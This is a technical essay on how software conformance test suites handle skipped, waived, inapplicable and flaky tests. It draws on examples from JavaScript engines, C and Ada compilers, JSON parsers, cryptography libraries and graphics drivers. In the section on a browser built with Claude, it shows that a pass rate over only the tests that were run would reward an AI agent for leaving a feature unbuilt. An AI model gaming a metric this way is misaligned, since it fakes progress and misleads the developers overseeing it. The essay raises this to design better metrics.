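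The file excludes another 14 tests because following the standard would make the engine slower. According to the comments, V8 behaves the same way, and in one case so do the engines of Firefox and Safari. This may be a sensible engineering decision, but the engine still fails these tests, because the standard doesn't exempt behaviour that several engines share.

Much of the file lists work still to be done. For example, the version in rquickjs 0.9.0 skipped tests for converting binary data to text, but the version in 0.12.0 runs them.

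### Internationalization and browser features

Internationalization is harder to classify. The functions that format dates, numbers and currencies for a particular language and region have their own specification, ECMA-402, and test262 keeps their tests in a separate directory. Moddable and QuickJS-ng's developers skip that directory. In their documentation, QuickJS-ng's developers give size as the reason and say the engine is unlikely ever to support these functions.

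An engine can conform to the core JavaScript standard, ECMA-262, without implementing ECMA-402, the internationalization standard, so a score for ECMA-262 can leave out the ECMA-402 tests. But many people who read that an engine passes 99% of JavaScript's conformance tests will expect it to format a date in French, since every major browser can. Leaving the tests out is legitimate if the claim is that the engine conforms to ECMA-262, but not if the claim is that it runs JavaScript written for browsers. Developers should name ECMA-262 in the claim and mention the missing functions next to the score.

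The exclusion also doesn't cover the few functions in the core standard that depend on language or region, such as localeCompare, which determines which of two strings sorts first. XS fails one localeCompare test, and Moddable rightly counts it as a failure.

Annex B of ECMA-262 describes older features that the standard requires only in web browsers, which makes them conditional requirements in the terms of the protocol questionnaires. Moddable skips the annex's tests because no product that uses XS is a browser, which is a legitimate reason. But XS does implement some of these features, such as String.prototype.substr. Under the ISO/IEC procedure, a supplier who claims an option must have it tested. Moddable should therefore either run the tests for those features or avoid claiming that XS conforms to that part of the annex.

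### A browser built with an AI agent

The experimental browser project "we" is meant to explore the limits of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In *Test262 test harness and initial pass rate*, the developer posting as pierrelf.com sets out a plan for adding test262 to the project. The developer asks for a pass rate in the form "X/Y tests passing" and writes that tests of unimplemented features "should be skipped, not fail".

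This is a good rule for daily development. A young engine lacks most of the language, and thousands of predictable failures would hide the few that reveal bugs in existing code. Skipping also removes accidental passes on tests that expect an error. For example, XS's skips include 189 tests of invalid programs that use proposed forms of import. XS would probably pass most of them without supporting those forms, because its parser would reject the unfamiliar syntax.

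The same number can mislead as a conformance score because the plan doesn't define Y. Suppose a suite has 10,000 tests, and 6,000 of them need features that the engine lacks. An agent then builds a feature that 1,000 of those tests cover, and the engine passes 600 of them:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | 3,600 | 4,200 |
| Tests run | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Share of tests run | 90% | 84% |
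| Share of all 10,000 tests | 36% | 42% |

The engine has improved, but it now passes a smaller share of the tests it runs. An agent told to raise that share would do better to leave the feature unbuilt. The share of all tests passed, counting skipped tests in the total, doesn't create this incentive, so it is the better target for an agent. Developers can still use skips to keep the list of failures readable.

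The project's code doesn't follow the plan exactly. The runner in *Test262 test harness*, from we (web engine), reads each test's feature tags but never uses them to skip tests. It skips all module tests and all asynchronous tests "for now", although the standard requires both modules and asynchronous functions. But it prints the number of passes, failures and skips, and a total that includes the skips, so a reader can calculate the pass rate with or without skipped tests.

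### Subsets fitted to the failures

Developers who choose a subset of tests after seeing the failures can leave out the tests that failed, and the resulting score is then weak evidence about the implementation. This is true even if they declare the subset, though some developers would argue that a declared subset can't mislead anyone because the reader knows exactly which tests the score covers.

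Suppose a suite has 50 features with 20 tests each, and an engine has an independent 90% chance of passing each test. The chance of passing all 20 tests for a feature is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so on average about six features will have perfect results. If the developers declare those six as their subset, they can report 100% on 120 tests. But the engine is no better at these features than at the others, and would pass only about 108 of 120 new tests of them. The developers' claim to conform on those six features is almost certainly false, even though they disclosed which tests they counted.

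Real failures tend to cluster because one missing function can make many tests fail. A perfect result on a real feature is therefore usually better evidence than in this example, though the bias is still in the same direction.

Choosing the subset to be tested before the scored run helps prevent an inflated score, but not if the developers have already run the suite privately, as Ada vendors did before the validators' visit. It also helps if someone other than the developers has divided the optional features into large groups. An Ada vendor whose compiler failed three tests of the real-time annex could withdraw its claim to the annex, but could not remove just those three tests. Buyers would then correctly learn that the compiler lacked validated support for the annex.

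### Requirements marked SHOULD

A SHOULD requirement falls between mandatory and optional. Under Bradner's definition, an implementation can fail a test of one and still conform, but only if its developers have a valid reason for not meeting the requirement.

Suppose a specification says that a server SHOULD compress large replies. If the developers of a server for tiny devices leave compression out because the processor is too slow, they could exclude the test. Developers who just haven't had time to write the compression code couldn't exclude it, because a lack of time isn't a reason to think compression is wrong for their server.

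This difference is hard to express in a questionnaire. The ISO/IEC guidance describes six main status values, including mandatory, optional and not applicable, but none means "recommended". Marking a SHOULD requirement as mandatory will count against products that the specification allows, while marking it as optional lets suppliers ignore it without giving a reason.

It is better to leave all SHOULD tests out of the main score, including the ones the implementation passes, and report them separately with a reason for each failure. If a server passes 45 of 50 such tests, a reader can then judge whether the five reasons are good.

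## Behaviour the specification leaves open

A specification can require a feature and still leave some of its details to the implementer. Every C compiler must support function calls, for instance, but the C standard doesn't fix the order in which a program evaluates a call's arguments. Some conforming compilers will therefore fail a test that expects one particular order. Developers can fairly object to such a test, but only if the standard leaves the point open. They can also mislabel a departure from the standard as a "choice".

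### Three kinds of open behaviour in C

C has separate terms for unspecified, implementation-defined and undefined behaviour. The definitions below follow ISO's *N2346 working draft* (2019), a draft of the current edition, ISO's *Information technology — Programming languages — C* (2024). Each line of this code contains one kind:

```
pair(putchar('A'), putchar('B'));   /* unspecified */
int a = -8 >> 1;                    /* implementation-defined */
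int n = INT_MAX; n = n + 1;         /* undefined */
```

Behaviour is unspecified when the standard provides two or more possibilities and doesn't require a particular one in any instance. Suppose a program calls a function with two arguments, and evaluating one prints A while evaluating the other prints B. The program may print AB or BA. A test can accept only these two outputs and fail a compiler whose program prints AA. It can't require AB, or even the same order every time, because the compiler may choose a different order for each call.

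Implementation-defined behaviour is unspecified behaviour where each implementation must document how it makes the choice. For example, shifting the bits of −8 one place to the right leaves a gap on the left. The result is −4 if the compiler fills the gap with a copy of the sign bit, or 2,147,483,644 for 32-bit integers if it fills the gap with a zero. A test can require the result that the compiler documents, so the expected value may differ between compilers.

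Behaviour is undefined when a program does something nonportable or erroneous, or uses erroneous data, and the standard imposes no requirements on what happens. An example is adding 1 to the largest value that an int can hold. The program may produce a strange number, stop, or do something that the compiler's manual describes, and a test can't require any of these outcomes.

A C compiler must, however, issue at least one diagnostic message if the source code breaks a syntax rule or a "constraint" (a restriction that the standard labels as such), even if the behaviour is also undefined. ISO's example is `char i; int i;`, which declares one variable twice with different types. A test can therefore require a message for this code, but it can't require anything about how the program would run.

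In C, behaviour is also undefined if the standard never defines it. Other specifications may lack this rule, so their silence may need interpretation. Ward (2025), in *Undefined behaviour in C23*, counted 221 numbered cases in SEI's table *Undefined Behavior*, which is based on an annex to the C standard. The table's first entry alone covers every violation of a "shall" that appears outside a constraint, so there are far more than 221 ways to reach undefined behaviour.

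The output of a "strictly conforming" C program doesn't depend on unspecified, undefined or implementation-defined behaviour, and the program stays within the standard's minimum limits. An ordinary C compiler must accept every such program. Someone who disputes a test of valid C code can therefore start by looking for a line that keeps the program from being strictly conforming.

### Where implementers document their choices

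A C compiler must come with a document that defines all its implementation-defined characteristics. *C Implementation-Defined Behavior*, a chapter in the manual for the GCC compiler, covers four editions of the C standard because some points are implementation-defined in only one edition. Some of GCC's choices also depend on the platform's conventions for compiled programs, so a tester looking up an expected value needs to know the edition and the platform. Ada has a similar requirement, and AdaCore's *Implementation Defined Characteristics* goes through the Ada standard's list point by point for the Ada compiler GNAT.

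Feather's *The meaning of "implementation-defined"* reported that a discussion in the C committee, WG14, had shown divergent views on the term. Decades after the first standard, the committee still had an open action item to clarify how the term differs from "unspecified" and whether the standard has to document the choices. If the standard lists the permitted results, a test can check that a compiler uses one of them. Otherwise, the test can only compare the compiler's behaviour with the compiler's documentation.

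### AdaMagic's missing integer types

Ada requires a type called INTEGER and permits others, such as SHORT_INTEGER and LONG_INTEGER. Intermetrics' AdaMagic compiler had neither. In its 1995 report, the Ada Validation Facility therefore counted 17 tests of SHORT_INTEGER and 16 of LONG_INTEGER as inapplicable. It did the same with two tests for a predefined integer type under any other name.

These exclusions are legitimate for the same reasons as the 1985 ones for floating-point precision. A compiler can conform without the types, and anyone can check whether it has them before running the tests.

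AdaMagic could hardly have offered LONG_INTEGER anyway, because Ada requires any type with that name to reach at least 2,147,483,647. On the Raytheon weapons-control computer it compiled for, its largest integer was 8,388,607, the limit for signed 24-bit numbers.

Sourceware's *RM 3.5.4(28)*, a page from GNAT's manual, also quotes the standard's advice on integer types. Compilers "should" support LONG_INTEGER if the target machine has 32-bit arithmetic, and the standard recommends no other named types apart from INTEGER. GNAT's developers provide more types to make it easier to work with C, and they acknowledge that they don't fully follow the advice. They can still claim conformance, but the tests for each extra type then apply.

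Sometimes a compiler's declaration determines whether a requirement applies. For example, two tests apply only if the compiler sets a constant called MACHINE_OVERFLOWS to true. They check that a program raises the proper exception when certain floating-point results are out of range. The AdaMagic compiler set the constant to false, so the tests didn't apply. If it had set the constant to true and raised no exception, the tests would have shown a fault.

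### Putting the compiler's own values into a test

If a compiler has a feature and only a detail such as its size varies, testers don't need to exclude the test. They can write it with placeholders and fill in the values that the implementation documents. In the Ada suite, testers replaced placeholders in the source code of some tests, while other tests took their values from a separate package called ImpDef. GNU (1993), a copy of that package, describes its entries as tailorable and supplies default values as a guide.

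For AdaMagic, the placeholder INTEGER_LAST became 8388607 and INTEGER_LAST_PLUS_1 became 8388608. With these values, a test can check that the compiler accepts its largest integer and rejects the next one. A test that used the limit of a 16-bit compiler would check the wrong boundary.

Two other placeholders stood for names of 200 characters, the maximum line length the testers used for AdaMagic. The names differed only in their last character, so a compiler that ignored the end of a long name would treat them as the same name.

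Testing a compiler against values its vendor declares works only if those values are accurate and the standard permits them. If a vendor declared that its largest INTEGER was 1,000, the compiler could pass every test built on that number, although Ada requires INTEGER to reach at least 32,767. The suite therefore also needs a test that compares the declared value with the standard's minimum.

Timing values are harder to check. ImpDef has one for how long a program needs to switch to another task and one for how long it needs to clear the queue of waiting tasks. According to a comment, the second should be about five times the first. AdaMagic's values were 0.5 and 5 seconds, a ratio of ten. A generous wait may be harmless, but it could hide a slow or faulty scheduler. Vendors should publish such values with the results, as the AdaMagic report does.

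Testers can't foresee every detail that a specification leaves open. Thirteen of the AdaMagic tests relied on a particular elaboration order, the order in which the parts of an Ada program run their set-up code, which Ada didn't require. The programme's technical authority had the testers add instructions that fixed the order, and AdaMagic then passed all 13. If the testers had excluded those tests, they would have learned nothing about the features the tests were meant to check.

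The testers modified the source code, processing or grading of 64 tests in all. The report gives the reason for each change and usually the exact lines that changed. Undocumented edits by the vendor could have produced the same final count, so a reviewer needs these details to tell whether an edit repaired a test or weakened it.

### Suites that mark open cases in advance

Some test suites mark in advance which behaviour the specification leaves open. The *JSON Parsing Test Suite* checks parsers for JSON, a text format for exchanging data. File names begin with "y_" if a parser must accept the contents, "n_" if it must reject them, and "i_" if it may do either. A file with an extremely large number, for example, is an "i_" file because the standard lets parsers limit the range of numbers.

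According to seriot.ch (2016), the article that introduced the suite, the author changed the labels on three groups of tests within ten days of publication after readers challenged them. Tests of extreme numbers went from "y_" to "i_", and tests of invalid character encoding from "n_" to "i_". Tests of certain unusual Unicode values went from "i_" to "y_", because readers had shown that parsers had less freedom there than the author first thought.

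An "i_" file is still worth running, because a parser may accept or reject the text but shouldn't crash on it, and the suite's runner records crashes and timeouts separately. But "i_" files shouldn't count as passes in the main score. Suppose a parser gives the right result on 252 of 280 "y_" and "n_" files, or 90%. If its developers add 35 "i_" files and count them all as passes, the score rises to 91.1%, even though the parser could fail those files only by crashing or timing out.

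One of the "n_" files contains `{"id":0,}`, whose last comma isn't allowed by JSON's grammar. However, the JSON standard, RFC 8259, says that a parser MAY accept non-JSON forms or extensions. A conforming parser could therefore accept the file and still fail the test, but the same argument would excuse accepting almost any invalid text.

A conforming parser can fail "y_" files too, because the standard lets parsers limit the length of strings and sets no minimum for that limit. seriot.ch points out that a parser unable to read strings longer than three characters would technically comply.

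"Conforms to RFC 8259" is such a weak claim that hardly any test result could contradict it. Developers can make a more useful claim, such as that their parser accepts exactly the texts in JSON's grammar, up to stated limits. All the "n_" files are then relevant.

According to dlang's *Review std.json wrt this article on JSON edge cases and ambiguities*, fixing some of the problems that the suite found in the D language's JSON library meant rejecting input that the library had previously accepted. The developers added an optional strict mode and kept a more lenient default. A score from strict mode is not evidence of how the library behaves by default.

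Wycheproof, a set of tests for cryptographic software, labels each test "valid", "invalid" or "acceptable". Trail of Bits, a security company, explains that software should ideally reject an "acceptable" case but may accept it.

Some Wycheproof tests allow more than one result, and flags on each test explain why. The format guide describes tests of legacy behaviour, where libraries accept slightly wrong formats for compatibility. For example, Java's standard library once encoded certain keys incorrectly, and some other libraries now accept those keys. Normally, neither accepting nor rejecting such input is a failure. Other tests cover edge cases that shouldn't normally arise but have a defined result. A library may reject the input or compute that result, but it fails if it computes anything else.

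A team that uses the suite can settle these cases for its own library. *Handle "acceptable" Wycheproof inputs unambiguously* describes how BoringSSL, Google's cryptography library, does this. To pass, the library must reject "acceptable" cases unless the developers have listed the cases' flags in advance. In the July 2026 code (BoringSSL, 2026), every flag on a test must be on the list. An "acceptable" test with no flags counts as valid, which is a small gap in the code.

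A Go runner, in a copy published by NetApp, is stricter. It stops with an error if an "acceptable" test has a flag that nobody has decided how to handle. Both runners set a definite expectation where the specification leaves the result open, so developers notice if the library's behaviour later changes.

A suite can also require different evidence from implementations with different designs, rather than letting any of them skip a test. XACML is a language for rules about who may access what, and one of its conformance tests uses a rule with a type error. According to Apache's *Special Instructions for Test Case II.C.14*, an implementation that might ever evaluate such a rule must return a specified error result. If an implementation would never evaluate such a rule, its developers must demonstrate that it rejects the rule beforehand.

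### GCC's objections to test suites

GCC's developers once kept a file called TESTS.FLUNK, which listed test failures that its author disputed. The most general complaint is about tests that fail a compiler for not producing an error message. The author argues that these tests are broken because C requires only a "diagnostic" for certain invalid programs, and a warning counts as one.

The standard's text largely supports this. It requires a compiler to issue at least one diagnostic message when a program breaks a syntax rule or constraint, and a footnote adds that the compiler may successfully translate an invalid program. ISO (2005) has the same requirement, word for word, from an earlier edition.

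The argument has limits, however:

- The compiler has to produce a message. If it accepts the invalid program silently, the test has found a real fault.
- The message has to count as a diagnostic. C defines diagnostic messages as a subset of the compiler's output and leaves the subset implementation-defined, so the documentation must include warnings in it.
- The #error directive is an exception. A programmer uses it to stop compilation deliberately, and the standard forbids a compiler to translate such a program successfully unless the directive is in a part that the compiler skips. A test can insist on failure there.

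The standard defines an implementation as software running under particular options. If the compiler issues the warning only with a stricter option, the developers can claim conformance for the compiler with that option, but not with its default settings.

Here too, repairing the test is better than excluding it. The repaired test should fail a compiler only if it gives neither a warning nor an error.

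Another entry in the file looks similar, but C allows only one result. A function's parameter list gives the name B the value 0, while a declaration outside the function gives it the value 1. One test expected the function to return 1, but the file's author thought it should return 0. The author is right. In C the inner declaration hides the outer one, so the test is wrong for every conforming compiler.

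### Deliberate deviation

TESTS.FLUNK also defends departures from "traditional" C, the language as it was before the first standard. Older compilers let a comment begin in one file and end in the file that includes it. GCC's mode for traditional C didn't allow this, and the author called the idea "quite ugly". That may be a good reason for the design, but the failure still counts against a claim that the mode is fully compatible with traditional C, though not against a claim to follow the C standard.

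A clearer case comes from Firefox, whose exclusion file for test262 lists three tests under "intentional alternative implementations". The tests concern two old function properties, caller and arguments, which let a script see which function called another and with what values. The standard puts properties with these names on the object that all functions inherit from, and requires an error when a script reads them there. Firefox uses them to provide the old behaviour instead.

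Mozilla labels the deviation openly and may have good reasons for it, such as keeping old websites working. But these tests are still failures, like those that QuickJS-ng's developers exclude for speed. Test262 is so large that counting all three as failures would lower the score by less than 0.01 percentage points.

Developers must document their choices where a specification makes behaviour implementation-defined, but documenting a choice doesn't make it permitted. In the Ada programme, Intermetrics could document AdaMagic's integer range and have the testers use it, but it still signed a declaration that there were no deliberate deviations other than omissions.

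### Questions that separate the cases

When developers say that a test fails because the specification leaves the behaviour open, a reviewer can ask three questions:

1. Does the text grant the freedom?
2. If the text requires documentation of the choice, have the developers provided it?
3. Does the observed behaviour stay within the permitted range?

If any answer is no, the implementation doesn't conform on that point. If all three are yes, the test is too strict for this implementation, and the developers can ask for the test to be repaired, supply their own value, or exclude the test.

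A specification can clearly leave a choice to implementers without making clear which choices are allowed. Ada 95 requires compilers to accept names of at least 200 characters, and one test checks that a compiler enforces some maximum. AdaMagic always accepted 200 characters, but beyond that its limit varied with the memory left in a buffer. The testers graded the test inapplicable while they waited for a ruling on whether a varying limit was allowed.

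A test's result doesn't answer these questions by itself. Suppose a test expects −4 from the earlier shift of −8, and five compilers with 32-bit integers run it:

| Documented way to fill the gap | Actual result | Test | Conforms on this point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the sign bit | −4 | Pass | Yes |
| Zero | 2,147,483,644 | Fail | Yes |
| Copy of the sign bit | 2,147,483,644 | Fail | No |
| Zero | −4 | Pass | No |
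| Not documented | −4 | Pass | No |

An exclusion is justified only for the compiler in the second row. The compiler in the third row fails the same way, and a reviewer can tell the two apart only by reading their documentation. A test that took its expected value from the documentation would give the right result in the first four rows. It would not work in the fifth, where the fault is that the compiler's behaviour is undocumented.

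## Limits of the platform, the test environment and the hardware

Developers also exclude tests because, they argue, the platform leaves them no choice. They use "platform limit" for at least four different problems, and only some of these justify an exclusion. A reviewer can begin by asking whether another conforming implementation could pass the test on the same platform:

| Problem | Could another implementation pass? | Treatment |
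|---|---|---|
| The platform lacks something the test is about | No, or only with unreasonable effort | Exclude the test if the specification allows for the lack |
| The runner cannot deliver the test | Not until someone repairs the runner | Repair the runner, and until then report the test as not run |
| The hardware computes wrongly | Sometimes, if software corrects the error | Count a failure, even if the suite's owner tolerates it |
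| The implementation is too slow or uses too much memory | Usually | Allow more time or memory, then grade the result |

The Khronos Group, an industry body, maintains SYCL, a standard for programming graphics chips and other accelerators in C++. Khronos' *Conformance Process* (2024) allows a vendor to skip SYCL tests that "cannot be passed" because of limitations in the computer or the target device. The vendor has to justify each skip, and the SYCL working group reviews the reasons.

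### A computer without files

The AdaMagic compiler targeted a Raytheon "bare machine", a computer that runs programs without an operating system. The implementation did not support external files, such as files on a disk, so in 1995 the Ada Validation Facility counted 241 tests of file operations as inapplicable.

The Ada standard had to allow for machines without a file system because many Ada programs run on computers built into other equipment, often without a disk. If the standard had required working files everywhere, vendors could have conformed on such machines only by writing a file system nobody needed. But if it had let vendors leave out the file library, programs that mention files would not compile there.

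Ada avoids both problems. The Ada Rapporteur Group's *1.1.3 Conformity of an Implementation* confirms that compilers must supply the required libraries. However, an attempt to create a file can raise an exception called USE_ERROR, which a program can catch and carry on.

The standard's wording needs some interpretation. In *Re: use_error*, tmoran (2001) quotes the exception as being for operations that are impossible because of "characteristics of the external file", which is an odd description of a machine that has no external files. In *Re: Validation on Embedded Systems*, Goodenough (1986) had read the earlier standard's rule as covering implementations that don't support some kinds of file at all, and believed that compilers for embedded machines had already passed validation on that basis. The 1995 testers cited an official commentary on the question.

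Ada's executable tests normally print PASSED, FAILED or NOT APPLICABLE themselves, but three of them aborted with AdaMagic. These tests try to create a file with an illegal name and expect the exception NAME_ERROR. They got USE_ERROR instead and didn't catch it. The testers regraded them as inapplicable, whereas a runner that treated every abort as a failure would have recorded three failures.

The opposite mistake can happen on an ordinary workstation. A compiler with an unfinished file library might also raise USE_ERROR there, and a test that treats the exception as proof that the machine cannot create files would print NOT APPLICABLE. The reviewer then needs to check whether other compilers can create files on that machine.

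Even on the Raytheon computer, another vendor might have built a small file system in memory. The exclusion is sound mainly because the standard doesn't require vendors to do so.

Another excluded test, from the real-time annex, checks where a task joins the queue when it becomes ready to run. The testers accepted that the Raytheon machine, because it has several processors, couldn't guarantee the conditions the test needs. That reason would apply to any compiler for the machine.

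### Missing hardware that software can replace

A missing instruction is a weaker excuse for skipping a test than a missing disk, because software can often do the instruction's job. Apple's M1 chip, for example, has no instructions for "image atomics", which let many parallel threads update a pixel without interfering with each other. Asahi Linux's *The first conformant M1 GPU driver* (2023) explains that the project's graphics driver instead calculates the pixel's address in memory and applies an ordinary atomic instruction to that address, which passes the conformance tests.

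Geometry shaders, small programs that generate shapes on the graphics chip, are a similar case. The OpenGL ES 3.2 graphics standard requires them, but according to Rosenzweig (2025), neither Apple's nor Arm's hardware supports them, and both companies' OpenGL drivers emulate them with general-purpose computation. By February 2024 the Asahi Linux driver also conformed to OpenGL ES 3.2, so the lack of hardware support could not have justified skipping these tests.

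It may still be unreasonable to expect emulation. Ada permits variations from the standard that are "impossible or impractical to avoid" in the environment where the implementation runs, if the vendor specifies them. "Impractical" is deliberately vague. AdaIC's *1.1.3 Conformity of an Implementation with the Standard* explains that limiting a source file to fewer than four lines is probably unreasonable and limiting it to fewer than four billion is probably reasonable. The rule's drafters didn't know where between the two a limit becomes reasonable.

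A vendor who relies on such a clause should therefore explain what a workaround would require. Some vendors don't need the clause. AdaCore, for example, declares no variations of this kind in GNAT's manual.

### Tests that the runner cannot deliver

If a runner can't load a test onto a device or collect its output, the result is a runner error. The specification's requirement still applies, so developers should repair the runner rather than declare the test inapplicable.

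A lack of file access can cause this problem too. Vulkan SC is a version of Khronos's Vulkan graphics standard for safety-critical systems, and some devices that use it can't read or write files. Most of the suite doesn't test file handling, but the runner needs files for test data and logs. The *Vulkan CTS README* describes a server program that testers can run on another machine to handle the files.

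In 1995, AdaMagic's testers worked around the missing disk by compiling the tests on a workstation, carrying the results to a second computer on magnetic tape and loading them onto the Raytheon machine from there. The missing disk therefore ruled out only the 241 tests of file operations.

Sometimes the test runner counts incorrectly. The runner for Khronos's OpenGL tests checked that the number of executed tests equalled the sum of passes, failures, unsupported tests and warnings. The sum left out waived tests, which the suite's owner permits an implementation to fail, so a run with waivers stopped with an error. Pälli's patch *framework: fix deinitSession when using waiver xml* added them to the sum. Deleting the waived tests from the run would also have prevented the error, but it would have removed them from the results.

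Until the repair is ready, developers should publish the number of tests not run. Suppose a suite has 1,000 tests, of which 930 pass, 30 fail and 40 never reach the device. Leaving out the 40 gives a score of 96.9%, but the full score could be from 93% to 97%, depending on how those 40 turn out. The 96.9% is near the top of that range, and it will be too high if the missing tests are harder than the rest, for instance because the runner loses the largest ones. Seconds_0's JavaScript contest had a related problem with tests that its host could not run.

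### Graphics chips that compute wrongly

The Vulkan conformance suite has about 2.8 million test cases, according to Garcia (2025), in *Vulkan CTS Tips & Tricks*. To be certified, an implementation has to finish every required test with an allowed result, and one of these is "Waiver". The waiver file by Khronos (2020) lists known hardware faults, along with the affected devices and tests. A copy from May 2024 has five entries:

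| Vendor | Fault | Device numbers | Tests or patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagination Technologies | Wrong filtering at the corners of certain textures | 1 | 38 |
| Imagination Technologies | Small error in negative values before filtering | 18 | 85 |
| Broadcom | No clipping by depth when the minimum and maximum depth are equal | 2 | 2 |
| Broadcom | Exponent ignored when calculating a depth adjustment | 5 | 1 |
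| NVIDIA | Unreliable synchronization of memory across the device | More than 100 | 1 |

The corner fault affects cube textures, which are six square images that surround a scene, like a painted sky. When a cube texture stores its values as 32-bit floating-point numbers, the affected chips return wrong values near the corners.

The argument against the waiver is that the specification requires the right values and these devices return wrong ones, so they don't conform on this point. The vendor can't excuse this by blaming the chip rather than the driver, because a Vulkan certificate covers both together. In the Ada programme, too, the "implementation" included the computers as well as the compiler.

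A driver can also correct some hardware faults. Asahi Linux's *Conformant OpenGL 4.6 on the M1* (2024) describes one that caused a single test failure. Graphics programs store images at several levels of detail, and a request for a level that doesn't exist should return zero. The M1 instead returns data from the last level. However, it returns zero if the horizontal coordinate is out of range, and no image can be wider than 16,384 pixels. The driver therefore changes the coordinate to 20,000 when a program requests a nonexistent level. This fix takes one instruction and lets the driver pass the test.

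Imagination's driver could perhaps correct the corners in software too, although this might slow down every program that uses such textures. The waiver file doesn't record whether anyone tried this, and each entry links to a discussion in Khronos's internal issue tracker, which outsiders can't read.

There is also a good case for the waiver. The vendor can't repair chips it has already sold, and the 38 tests are about one in every 74,000 tests. Without a certificate, buyers would lose a useful assurance about everything else. The suite's owner, not the vendor, grants the waiver and names the devices and tests it covers. If another company's chip fails the same tests, the failures still count. Programmers can also look up the fault and avoid it.

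Both arguments can be right, because they concern different claims. Khronos can certify the device with a waiver, but nobody should claim that it meets the whole specification. A pass fraction should count the 38 tests as failures, which would lower it by only about 0.001 percentage points. The waiver matters because certification is all-or-nothing. The Android Open Source Project's *drawElements Quality Program Tester Core* (2014), part of the code that runs these tests, counts waived tests separately from passes, so testers can calculate this fraction.

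The waiver file has some weaknesses:

- The corner fault affects some versions of four chip models, but the entry has only one device number and an unfinished note asking someone to specify the devices. The number also lacks the prefix that marks most of the others as hexadecimal, so software might read it as a different device.
- The runner omits waived tests on the affected devices. If a new driver corrected the fault, nobody would see an unexpected pass.
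- NVIDIA's entry uses wildcards to cover a whole group of tests. This could also hide failures with a different cause.

A waiver may need to cover more tests as the suite grows. *Add Imagination waiver #229* (2020) extended an existing waiver to newly written tests that exposed the same fault. This is reasonable because the waiver's rationale applies equally to them, but each addition needs evidence that the fault is the same.

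Khronos grants waivers for only some of its standards. For WebGL, which lets web pages draw with the graphics chip, Khronos' *Rules for Claiming a Conformant WebGL Implementation* allow no exceptions for failing tests. If a browser's implementation passes on two operating systems but fails on a third because of graphics driver bugs, it does not yet conform. Its developers may still publish the percentage of tests it passes. Mozilla's Firefox code still contained the no-exceptions rule in April 2026.

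Khronos gives security as the reason, since even one failing test may indicate a serious vulnerability. Web pages run code from strangers, so a fault that only spoils a picture in one program might let an attacker read private data in another. A suite's owner can reasonably tolerate a hardware fault in one setting and reject it in the other.

### Slow tests and tests that run out of memory

If a faster implementation finishes the same test on the same machine, the platform isn't the obstacle. The slower one may still conform, because most language specifications don't set a time limit for ordinary operations.

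Raising the time limit helps to distinguish slowness from wrong behaviour. Suppose that a test times out after 60 seconds, and the developers raise the limit to 600. There are three possible outcomes:

- The test passes after 80 seconds. The implementation is slow but gives the right result.
- The test fails after 80 seconds. The timeout was hiding a wrong result.
- The test is still running after 600 seconds. The implementation may be extremely slow, or it may never finish.

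No time limit can show for certain whether an implementation is slow or stuck. Developers of one open-source graphics driver skip a test that was still running after three hours. Running smaller versions of a test can help tell the difference. The implementation is probably just slow if the running time grows steadily with the amount of work, and probably stuck if even a tiny version never finishes.

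A test may be needlessly slow. Garcia asks developers to report tests that take too long to run, and even tests that take too long to skip. If the whole suite takes too long, testers can split it rather than drop the slow parts. Vulkan's rules allow up to 16 parts, which can run on different devices if each device represents the same product. The vendor must submit the full logs of every part.

When a test runs out of memory, the Android Open Source Project's code records a "resource error", counts the test as failed and ends the session, so the tests due to run later have no results. Developers should rerun those later tests separately, or at least report them as not run.

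A specification may excuse an implementation for running out of memory if the implementation reports the problem properly, but never for producing a wrong answer without warning. An Ada compiler, for example, may reject a program that exceeds its capacity, but it has to identify the program as too large or raise an exception at run time.

### Flaky tests

A flaky test gives results that vary between runs of the same implementation. Skip lists for open-source graphics drivers contain many of them. Some tests hang at random on one chip, and others pass and fail with no clear pattern. According to one list, slow compilation causes flaky results because it sometimes takes a test past its time limit.

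Developers can often narrow down the cause by running the test many times and recording every result. Here are three tests, each run 20 times with a normal time limit and 20 times with a much longer one:

| Test | Normal limit | Longer limit | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 passes, 6 timeouts | 20 passes | Slowness |
| B | 14 passes, 6 wrong results | 14 passes, 6 wrong results | A fault in the implementation or the test |
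| C | 14 passes, 6 timeouts | 14 passes, 6 timeouts | An occasional hang |

A single run of any of these would probably have passed. For test B, the developers still have to find out whether the fault is in the implementation or the test. If the specification permits several results, they should change the test to accept all of them. If it requires one result, an implementation that produces it 70% of the time doesn't conform.

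Flakiness can be the fault a test is designed to find. NVIDIA's waiver covers chips that can't *reliably* synchronize memory. Such a chip may well pass a synchronization test on most runs, but programs need synchronization to work every time, so skipping the test as "flaky" would hide the fault.

Choosing the best of several runs inflates the score. If runs are independent and a test passes each one with probability p, it passes at least one of k runs with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A test that passes half the time has a 97% chance of passing at least once in five runs.

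Suppose that an implementation always passes 950 of a suite's 1,000 tests and passes each of the other 50 half the time. The expected score depends on how its developers use the runs:

| Scoring rule | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Use a single run | 97.5% |
| Use the best of five complete runs | 97.9% |
| Use each test's best result from five runs | 99.8% |
| Count only tests that pass all five runs | 95.2% |

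Only the last rule comes close to 95%, the share of tests that the implementation passes reliably. Retrying only the failures is a milder form of choosing the best result. With one retry, a test that passes half the time will pass 75% of the time. Retries are fair when the runner broke down, provided the developers set the policy in advance, as *GameEngineBench* did.

Rare failures take many more runs to detect. A test that fails 1% of the time has an 82% chance of passing 20 times in a row, and needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of failing at least once. Developers should therefore publish the counts, such as 297 passes in 300 runs, instead of reporting only a pass.

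## Wrong tests and who may withdraw them

Some tests are wrong for every implementation, like the C test that expected an outer declaration to override an inner one. Developers who remove a test that their implementation fails raise their score by the same amount whether the test is wrong or correct. Several organizations that own large suites therefore don't let developers decide alone which tests are wrong.

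### What makes a test wrong

The Ada Validation Facility's 1995 report on AdaMagic gives the same three grounds for withdrawing a test as the 1985 reports. Suppose a language requires its square-root function to raise an error for negative numbers. A test of the function could be wrong in any of these ways:

- Its objective is invalid. The test checks that the function raises an error for zero, which the language doesn't require.
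- It fails to meet its objective. The author wanted to check a negative number but typed 4 instead of −4. A correct function returns 2 and fails.
- Its own code is illegal. The test calls the function with two arguments where the language allows only one, so a correct compiler rejects the program before the function runs.

The illegal code has to be accidental, because the Ada suite also has "class B" tests that break the language's rules on purpose to check that the compiler detects the errors.

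A test can also fail to meet its objective by passing every implementation, for example by printing PASSED whether or not the function raises an error. Upstream should withdraw or repair such a test too, because it adds an unearned pass to every score. But implementers have little reason to complain about a test that their implementations pass.

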